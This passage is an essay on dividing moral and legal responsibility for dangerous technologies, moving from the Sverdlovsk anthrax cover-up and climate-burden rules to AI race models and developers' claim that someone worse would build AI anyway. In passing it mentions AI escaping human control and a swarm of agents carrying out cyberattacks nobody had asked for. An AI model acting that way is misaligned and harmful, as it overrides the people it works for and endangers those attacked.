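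Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. In 1993 the pathologists and American colleagues published evidence from 42 autopsies that the victims had breathed in the spores. People who catch anthrax from meat usually have a different pattern of damage.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues traced the spores to the military laboratory. They interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where each patient had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died further along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.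 At least 66 people died, and the true number may be higher because of the missing records.

Meselson had earlier found the story about meat plausible, which shows that a state can mislead even an expert when it controls the hospitals, the archives and the border. Exxon could not have done this with climate change, because thousands of outside scientists could study the same atmosphere. People may also have died because of the lie. Some victims fell ill only weeks after the release. Health workers gave out antibiotics and vaccine, but an immediate announcement that the spores were airborne would have told people they needed treatment even if they had never touched the meat. The officials can therefore be blamed for concealing the release, even if the accident was an honest mistake.

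### When the builders give the warning

AI developers, by contrast, have publicly warned about the risks of their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25% chance that AI would turn out very badly. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) argues that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks so publicly.

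Companies that sell shares to the public also have to warn investors. Microsoft warned in its 2025 annual report that problems in developing and using AI might harm its reputation or expose it to liability. Such filings are meant to describe threats to shareholders' money, so a danger to other people matters in them mainly if it could lead to lawsuits or lost customers.

A filing can still be evidence of what a company knew, especially if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. The next month its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company could face a similar claim if it warned that its systems "might"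 evade human control when they had already done so in a serious way.

According to VandeHei and Allen, a plaintiff's lawyer will tell the jury that the companies said their products were dangerous and sold them anyway, and defence lawyers will answer that the companies spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them.

A company that publicly warns of a harm cannot later claim to be surprised by it, but it already knew of the risk before it gave the warning. A rival that privately expected the same harm and said nothing would have known just as much, and would also have denied everyone else a chance to prepare. The company that gave the warning is therefore less to blame than the silent one, even though the warning makes it easier to sue.

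The defence also has a weakness, because warning people does not secure their consent. A warning on a cigarette packet lets a smoker decide whether to take the risk, but people who read Amodei's warning in an interview cannot opt out of a worldwide disaster. A company that believes there is a 25% chance of a very bad outcome owes the public an explanation of why it is going ahead. A common explanation is that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway, but that claim also needs to be justified.

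Candour about a specific risk also deserves more credit than general alarm, partly because it gives critics something to check. A hospital or a government learns very little about what to do from a statement that AI might end humanity. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people trying to make biological or similar weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Outsiders could then ask what the tests had found and whether the safeguards worked.

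### When it pays not to look

Product liability often depends on whether a danger was foreseeable, and punitive damages on whether the company knew about it and went ahead anyway. VandeHei and Allen therefore expect company lawyers to push for less candour. The same pressure can discourage a company from testing for dangers, because the results could be used against it in court.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its product has a serious defect. A test costs $2 million, repairing the defect would cost $20 million, and leaving it alone would cause $100 million of harm. Testing, and repairing the defect if there is one, costs $4 million on average and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so the company ought to test. But if it is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it pays nothing if it doesn't test.

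Making the company pay for harm it *should* have known about helps only if courts can tell what it should have known. In this example, testing saves the company money only if a court would hold it liable for its ignorance more than 40% of the time. An outsider may find it hard to show that a company should have run a test nobody had thought of. A rule that made the company pay for any harm, whatever it knew, would remove the advantage of ignorance, at least for harms small enough that the company could afford to pay for them.

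The example assumes that the company can repair what it finds. A company has more reason to avoid looking if it might find a danger that it cannot fix in a product it intends to sell anyway, because knowing about the danger could expose it to punitive damages on top of ordinary ones. Conscientious companies also face a risk, since an engineer's speculative worry in an email can look like proof of guilt after an accident, even if the company investigated it and had good reason to dismiss it.

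Disclosure duties can change these incentives, but a duty to report only what a company knows still gives it a reason not to investigate. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires chemical companies to report evidence that a substance poses a substantial risk, so a company that had never studied PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, would have had nothing to report. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty after the Environmental Protection Agency accused it of withholding information about PFOA for more than twenty years. The penalty was less than 0.05 percent of the company's annual sales, which exceeded $25 billion.

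Drug regulation discourages companies from staying ignorant of risks by requiring them to run trials before they can sell a medicine. Aviation encourages reporting: since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar protection could stop courts from treating an AI company's honest safety reports as admissions of guilt. It should not cover a decision to ignore what the reports found, or companies could escape liability just by filing them.

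California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time. Regulators could close this gap by setting minimum standards for monitoring, or by giving outside testers enough access to find problems that a company would rather not look for.

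## Rules for dividing responsibility among several contributors

By the early 1980s Exxon, the US government and many academic scientists had good reason to expect global warming. When several parties knowingly contributed to a danger, showing that one of them is responsible doesn't settle how much it should do or pay. Philosophers have mostly argued over three rules. Under the contributor rule, those who caused the problem pay; under the beneficiary rule, those who gained from it; and under the ability rule, those who can best afford it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists all three among the main principles proposed for a fair climate treaty. Vanderheiden writes in *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* that the question of who should pay is the primary obstacle to an effective climate regime.

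### Where each rule breaks down

The contributor rule is better known as "polluter pays". David Miller's *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) gives two reasons for it. The rule discourages pollution, and people who expect to keep the good results of their actions should also bear the bad ones.

The rule is hardest to apply when contributors were excusably ignorant of the harm. Someone who burned coal in 1890 had no reason to think it would warm the planet. Miller suggests that emitters should have known by about 1985, while other critics of the rule use 1990. But ignorance may excuse a party from blame without excusing it from paying. Miller imagines a factory owner who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, then learns that it has done lasting damage. Miller wouldn't blame the owner but would normally still require them to repair the damage. The philosopher Henry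 Shue argues similarly that countries can be liable for harm for which they are not morally to blame.

Ignorance could also excuse only about half of the carbon emitted by 2015. According to Jones, the world emitted as much between 1990 and 2015 as it did from 1751 to 1989. The fraction that ignorance could excuse has fallen since.

Miller also excuses early emitters because he thinks each extra tonne does more damage than the last, so emissions before 1985 would have done fairly little harm if everyone had stopped then. If ten travellers load their bags onto one camel and it collapses, they share responsibility regardless of who loaded last, because all of them could see what was coming. Early emitters could not foresee the harm, and later emitters could have cut back. The philosopher Joseph Chan answered with the example of a fallen tree that one group has used as a bridge for trade for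 years and another has hardly used. When the second group starts trading too, the trunk needs replacing, and Chan thinks the heavy users should pay most of the cost. Miller replies that this assumes each crossing weakened the trunk. That assumption seems right for carbon dioxide. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so early emissions left less room for later ones.

The beneficiary rule avoids the problem of ignorance because it applies regardless of what anyone knew. It can also reach people who did nothing themselves. In one of Miller's examples, someone who knowingly keeps a painting that a grandfather stole is perpetuating an injustice and should give it back. The rule is much weaker when nobody stole anything and people simply received a benefit. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system, entertain the whole street with it, and then tell you it's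 your turn to run it for a day. You enjoyed the broadcasts, but you never asked for them and could hardly avoid hearing them. The rule can also let off the worst offenders, since a company that endangers a million people and loses money doing so has no profit to hand over.

The argument for the ability rule is that it gets the work done with the least sacrifice, since a rich country can spend a billion dollars without closing hospitals. But a country that avoided a dangerous technology and saved its money would have to pay for one that did neither, and contributors who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. Yet a passer-by who can easily save a drowning child must do so even if somebody else pushed the child in. These intuitions are compatible if acting first and paying in the end are separate duties. The passer-by must rescue the child, but may then ask the person who pushed the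 child in to pay for a ruined coat.

### A 100-unit bill

Suppose a firm runs a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses. A small state licensed the laboratory and then skipped the inspections. Another state, which is rich, had no part in this, but its patients buy the laboratory's cheap vaccines. Making the laboratory safe will cost 100 units.

Suppose the firm accounts for 70% of the danger and the licensing state for 30%. Each year the firm gains 50 units from the laboratory, the licensing state gains 30 in taxes and wages, and the third state gains 20 in cheaper medicine. The firm can spare 40 units, the licensing state 60 and the third state 300.

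| Rule | Firm | Licensing state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors pay | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Beneficiaries pay | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Those who are able pay | 10 | 15 | 75 |

The firm pays seven times as much under the contributor rule as under the ability rule, while the third state pays nothing under the contributor rule and three-quarters of the bill under the ability rule. The licensing state pays between 15 and 30 whichever rule is used, so it has the least to gain from disputing the choice.

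The 70 and 30 are the least reliable numbers in the example. Analysts can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a laboratory and a licence have no common unit. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for such cases, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Because the danger would not exist without both the laboratory and the licence, this method would split the bill equally between the firm and the licensing state. The objection that running a laboratory contributes more than signing a form is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about fault or control rather than a measurement of causes.

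The contributor rule is also impractical here because it charges the firm 70 units and the firm has only 40. If the two states cover the missing 30 in proportion to what they can spare, the licensing state pays 35 in total and the third state 25. Each party then owes money according to its contribution, and any shortfall is divided according to ability to pay. When a danger has to be fixed before anything goes wrong, this is better than leaving the laboratory 70% repaired.

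### Miller's several connections

Miller argues that no single rule is enough. He starts from a "connection theory" of who has to put a bad situation right. He thinks it is morally intolerable to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we have to hold somebody responsible, and we look for whoever has a suitable connection to the victims. Brooks criticises this theory in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. A thesis by Dzah lists six such connections from Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*. A party may have caused the harm, be morally to blame for it, have benefited from it, be able to remedy it, or belong to the same community as the victims. The sixth is "outcome responsibility", which means having to bear the burdens that result from one's own actions even when one is not to blame for them.

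Dzah reads Miller as weighting the six connections equally. If the three rules in the table had equal weight, the firm would bear about 43 units, the licensing state 25 and the third state 32. If contribution counted twice as much as benefit or ability, the shares would be 50, 26 and 24. People who accept that several connections matter can therefore disagree about the weights and still reach fairly similar shares, whereas people who each insist on one rule differ by as much as 75 units. But the theory doesn't specify the weights, and a firm's lawyers and its neighbours will choose different ones.

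Brooks's main objection is that, under Miller's theory, the duty to remedy a harm might fall on a richer neighbour instead of the state that caused it and is to blame for it. That would be unfair, though less so if the neighbour could recover the money later. Brooks also points out that no international mechanism holds the guilty state to account, so in practice the neighbour might never recover it. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) reworks the theory so that the case for making the affluent act rests on their special relationship to the problem as well as on their wealth.

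On climate change, Miller used ability to decide which societies should take part and contribution since the 1990s to adjust how much each should bear, rather than averaging the rules. He would exempt societies in which poverty is endemic. The others would bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth, except that countries that kept emitting above the 1997 Kyoto Protocol limits would bear more. This loses the appealing simplicity of "polluter pays", but it takes account of polluters who are poor and those who did not know their emissions were harmful.

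### Young's alternative to blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that dividing blame was the wrong approach to harms that many people produce by following ordinary rules. Her example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing made in sweatshops. The retailer J.C. Penney contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, its orders passed through an American importer, a local exporter and a contractor before reaching many small factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. Young thought factory owners who break the law should be punished, but many of them are barely solvent, and if one factory shuts, others are likely to open.

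Young therefore proposed a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can do only by acting together. Shoppers have this responsibility without being guilty of anything, and so do the sweatshop workers, who have the strongest reason to want change and know the most about conditions in the factories.

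Participants don't all have to do the same things. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) explains that Young, in her later book *Responsibility for Justice*, gave four criteria for working out what each should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the laboratory case, the firm and the licensing state have the most power. The third state's patients are privileged because they get cheap vaccines while other people live beside the danger. The neighbours have the greatest interest in making the laboratory safe. Its scientists may have the most collective ability, if they belong to a union or professional society that could refuse unsafe work. The criteria don't yield percentages, so they can't divide a 100-unit bill, but they are more useful for deciding who should campaign, who should inspect and who should refuse to sign.

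Gunnemyr objects that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. People who have no connection to child prostitution but could greatly reduce it surely have some responsibility to do so, yet under Young's model they have none. Participation is not sufficient either, because some participants have a good excuse or more urgent duties. Gunnemyr suspects that participation only seems to matter because most participants also cause the injustice, benefit from it, are to blame for it, have ties to its victims or can stop it, a list close to Miller's.

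Other critics think the model is too lenient. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it plays down the culpability of American voters, as a political body, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. In a foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum asked why people who neglect their forward-looking task year after year don't eventually become guilty of doing so. Nussbaum's objection seems right, and it matters most for powerful parties. Young never meant to replace blame altogether, and her model suits a shopper much better than a company whose own scientists have explained the danger to its board.

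### Why the climate convention names two grounds

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change commits governments to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but they did not agree on a rule for dividing the responsibility. "Common" means that no country can dismiss the problem as someone else's. A poor country can read "differentiated responsibilities" as meaning that the countries that emitted the most carbon should pay, while a rich one can read "respective capabilities" as meaning that it is helping because it has the money. The Rio Declaration of the same year likewise mentions both the pressure that developed countries put on the environment and the technology and money they have. The United States stated for the record that it accepted no liability.

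Miller observes that negotiators tend to favour whichever principle suits their country. But having to argue from a principle still limits them, because no delegation can openly propose that everyone else act while it does nothing.

The compromise held while both readings applied to roughly the same countries. According to Jones, the United States had produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. India, Africa and South America had each produced about 3%. In 1992 the negotiators listed the industrialised countries in an annex, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for those countries. But the economies and emissions of China, Brazil and South Africa grew quickly. By 2017 China had produced nearly 13% of cumulative emissions but was still not on the list, and richer countries in particular came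 to see the list as outdated. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead requires a pledge from every country, though poorer countries can make part of theirs conditional on outside support.

Kyoto's negotiators also set targets relative to past emissions, usually those of 1990, so a country that had polluted more could generally go on polluting more. Philosophers call this "grandfathering". Hardly anyone defends it on principle, and it almost reverses the contributor rule. Hayward, in *Climate Change and Ethics*, treats it as a pragmatic compromise that may be better than no agreement if big polluters would accept nothing else. Applied worldwide, it would entrench existing inequalities and prevent poorer countries from tackling energy poverty.

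### When there are more than enough causes

All of these rules assume that we can tell who contributed. Suppose ten factories each tip a barrel of waste into a lake, and eight barrels are enough to kill the fish. Every owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died without that owner's barrel, which is the same excuse as that of a director whose single vote changed nothing. Philosophers call such a harm *overdetermined*. (The claim that a rival would build a dangerous technology anyway is different, because the rival has not yet built it.)

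The excuse has some force because judgements of responsibility are supposed to guide what people do. Szigeti (2015), in *Seumas Miller*, a reply to another philosopher, argues that we should pay special attention to actions that are necessary or sufficient for a harm, and a single barrel is neither. But Szigeti doesn't conclude that actions that are neither are always permissible. List's test for directors gives one reason they might not be, since each barrel was a necessary part of some set of eight that was enough to kill the fish. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

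Another answer relies on probability. The owners have to decide before they know what the others will do, so any owner's barrel might be the eighth. If each of the other nine owners independently has a 70% chance of tipping, the chance that exactly seven of them do is about 27%, which is a large risk of killing a lake. If each has a 99% chance, that risk falls to about 0.3%. The argument from probability is therefore weakest where a harmful practice is almost universal, and in those cases only an argument like Parfit's works.

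Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. When each of several contributors did enough to cause the harm alone, this test would clear all of them, so courts have made exceptions. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of similar size and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other.

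Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect all the damages from any of the wrongdoers, who can then recover the others' shares from them. If the laboratory's leak did 100 units of damage and the firm went bankrupt, victims could collect all 100 from the licensing state. If each party owed only its own share, they would get 30. The rule makes the other wrongdoers, rather than the victims, bear the risk that one wrongdoer goes bankrupt. This seems fair when the remaining wrongdoer had a large part in the harm, but it is harsh on a rich defendant who was 5% at fault, and most American states have limited the rule.

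*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. One company's product had presumably caused her injury, so it was not overdetermined, but every company could say that the pills were probably someone else's. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

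This *market-share liability* is fairer than it first appears, because each company pays roughly the right total even though it may pay the wrong people. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 women $1 million of harm each, and one company sold 20% of it. Paying a fifth of every claim costs the company $200 million, about what it would owe if everyone could identify the 200 or so women its pills injured. The company also gains nothing by arguing that pharmacists would have sold a competitor's pills if its own had been unavailable.

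Market-share liability works only if the companies' products are about equally dangerous. Carbon dioxide meets that condition, though plaintiffs in climate suits face other difficulties in proving causation. Virus laboratories and AI models don't, since one careless developer with 2% of the market might create more danger than all its competitors together. Victims may also receive less than their full damages. In 1988 the California Supreme Court decided that each manufacturer of the drug DES owed only its own share, so nobody pays the shares of companies that no longer exist.

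### A survey of AI experts

Most of the harm that people worry about from advanced AI has not happened, so there are few damages to divide and the question is who should act. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries this question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, those with relevant knowledge rated the responsibility of seven kinds of party from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

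Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most of them. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it, such as employees subject to its decisions, mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts rated them among the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that such people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would misplace accountability. Young would agree that they have little power, but would still want them to organise.

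Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of how far a party should lead (obligation), whether it has the skills and resources to act (capability) and how much it contributes to the harm (causal influence). Capability and causal influence correspond closely to the ability and contributor rules, but the definition leaves out benefit. The experts gave one number for all three, so the ratings don't show which consideration mattered. A government might get a 5 because it can pass laws, and a developer because it builds the model. Someone who thinks responsibility should fall on contributors and someone who thinks it should fall on those able to act could therefore cite the same median.

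The experts know more than most people about what a developer can control, so their opinions on capability and causal influence are useful evidence. But they have no similar expertise in whether contributing to a danger should count for more than being able to reduce it. Even if every expert supported the ability rule, a capable bystander could still reasonably object to it. The panel was also unrepresentative of the people at risk. 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and people especially worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

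The choice of rule matters little for the leading developers, which build the models, profit from them and have the means to make them safer. It matters much more for companies that supply computing power or data, which the experts rated as less responsible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that more data would not resolve the disagreement about these suppliers, because it is largely about values and depends on how much weight to give remote causes.

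## Whether competition excuses taking risks

Companies and governments that build dangerous technologies often say they would rather go slower but a rival would not. This could be true, because competitors can end up taking risks that they would all prefer nobody took. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked competition among the five most severe AI risks and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. But even if competition explains why a company takes a risk, it may not excuse taking it.

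### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

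A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both took full precautions, the stronger team would win by 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing would go wrong, which is worth 1 to the stronger team and 0.5 to the weaker one. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead, which tempts the weaker team to cut further. The cuts stop when the stronger team's safety level reaches 0.6. The weaker team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting its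 rival win is worth 0.3 (60% of 0.5).

So the stronger team still wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster. The race reduces the expected value of the outcome from 1 to 0.6 for the stronger team and from 0.5 to 0.3 for the weaker one.

The paper's formulas give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities. With a maximum capability of 2, the results are:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
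|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger usually increases with the number of competing teams and the enmity between them. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase it. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

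### When rivals have reason to slow down

Teams in that model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

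If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable but racing at full speed forever is not, because each firm would do better to hold back. If it is in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

For example, suppose that full-speed progress by both firms raises each one's profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at 60% of full speed. Both firms then earn more by keeping level with safety research than by racing if the effective risk from racing exceeds 4% a year (the 10% growth times the 40% of speed they give up). So even selfish rivals don't have to race when the danger is great enough. But because these firms count a disaster only as lost profit, they would still prefer to race at a risk of 3% a year, which few people outside the companies would accept.

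Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This need not contradict the older model, because firms that can respond to each other can use what they know to check that a rival has slowed down.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states could also have selfish reasons to stop. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version with invented odds shows why the choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose two equally matched states each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state racing alone wins 90% of the time. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe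 loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

| This state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Whatever its rival does, a state does best by racing if C is below about 2 and by pausing if C is above about 22. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so both would pause if each trusted the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues also consider an unequal case, where a confident leader pauses but a laggard races because it sees its only chance to catch up.

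The decision to race depends on how bad each government *believes* a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls as signs that this belief is growing stronger. Someone who says AI might kill everyone but races anyway must think either that losing to the rival would be nearly as bad or that taking part makes the disaster less likely, and both claims need evidence.

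### A gap that was not there

Governments have raced to catch up with rivals who were not ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles built in response, tended to give the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the estimates more believable by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of spy-plane photographs that he kept secret.

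By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four, and the United States already had several dozen. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that his country had built more than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how far the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American one, but the United States did not become safer by responding to the imaginary missile gap of 1960.

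The same pressures could affect AI policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they think the alternative is falling behind. It also argues that a race would increase secrecy, making it harder to discover that a supposed lead isn't real.

Governments often create the race among companies too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories, and China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The US government spends far less on checking AI models for danger. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*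 (2026), its testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Companies that race under these conditions are responding partly to incentives governments created, but they also appeal to rivalry themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the US government to shield it from state AI laws and to let it train on copyrighted works.

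### "If we do not, someone worse will"

Anthropic has given a clear version of this excuse, which Lawfare quotes. It calls its work "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If we do not build the technology, a rival will build it about as soon.
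2. The rival would be more dangerous than we are.
3. Our taking part does not make the rival so much faster or more careless that it cancels out this advantage.
4. We could not reduce the danger more in some other way.
5. We may endanger people if someone else would otherwise endanger them more.

The missile gap is a reason to be cautious about claims that a rival is close behind. Competition also stops being an excuse for taking risks once the rival drops out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He left in late 1944 after learning that it had given up trying, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

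Chinese AI developers are real competitors, and anyone can test the models they release, but this doesn't show how soon they would reach a dangerous capability if the leading American developers slowed down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because China could dominate them militarily if it got ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model would not be enough to win a war, because drones, for example, also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers. Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns AI might escape human control but assumes it would obey China's government.

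Each competitor tends to regard itself as the safe one, and they cannot all be right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race for human-level AI, calls one version of this problem the "Saviour's Trap": a player that thinks AI would be safer in its own hands has an extra reason to win. A developer can support its claim with a better safety record, and some records probably are better than others. But in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had milder incidents similar to one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

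Even a safer developer can increase the risk of disaster by joining a race. Suppose that a rival working alone would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company then enters, and the rival hurries to compete, which raises its risk to 40%. The newcomer's own risk is 20%. If each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is still 30%, and it would be higher if haste raised the rival's risk above 40%.

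In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company can also start a "race to the top", because other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. There is some evidence for this. When Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

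The principle that we may do something dangerous because someone worse would otherwise do it could justify a great deal. Defenders of the British slave trade argued that other countries would take it over if Britain gave it up. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered in 1792 that the trade would never end if every country waited for all the others. Britain banned it in 1807 and then pressed other countries to follow. Foreign traders did continue the Atlantic trade until the 1860s, but that hardly justified Britain's taking part.

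The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Taking it seems right if judged only by its results. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to those of others. His objection is less persuasive when billions of lives are at stake, because someone who could greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe has a strong reason to do so even by distasteful means. The excuse that someone worse would otherwise do the work is therefore possible in principle, but it needs good evidence that joining makes things much better.

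### Threats and overfishing

A company that says it has no choice is making a claim rather like the defence of duress, which excuses people who commit a crime because someone has threatened them. English law limits this defence to threats of death or serious injury. It generally denies it to people who voluntarily joined criminals and should have foreseen the pressure, and never allows it for murder.

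By these standards, a company that fears losing customers has a very weak excuse. Nobody threatened its founders with violence to make them start an AI company, and they could see that they would have competitors. A government that fears conquest is much closer to duress. But even a real threat to one country may not justify endangering everyone else, since most of the people at risk did not make the threat and gain nothing from defeating it.

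Overfishing is a better comparison. If one boat stays in harbour, the others catch the fish it would have caught, so its owner loses money without saving the stock. It would be harsh to blame an owner who keeps fishing but supports a quota and obeys it. An owner who campaigns against the quota or hides part of the catch doesn't have that excuse.

A leading AI developer, however, is more like one of the three or four largest boats in a fishing fleet than one of thousands of small ones. Its actions change what the others expect and how fast they have to go to keep up, so it has less reason than a small boat to assume that holding back would be futile.

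### What a competitor still owes

Even if stopping alone would be futile, a company could still support binding rules, disclose what it is doing and commit to stopping if its rivals stop. None of these steps requires it to fall far behind, so a company that refuses to take them can hardly claim that it races only because it has to.

DuPont showed in the 1980s that a market leader can support binding rules. It was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and had opposed limits on them. In 1986 it began to support international limits, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. It had commercial reasons, including its research into substitutes, but the limits applied to its competitors too.

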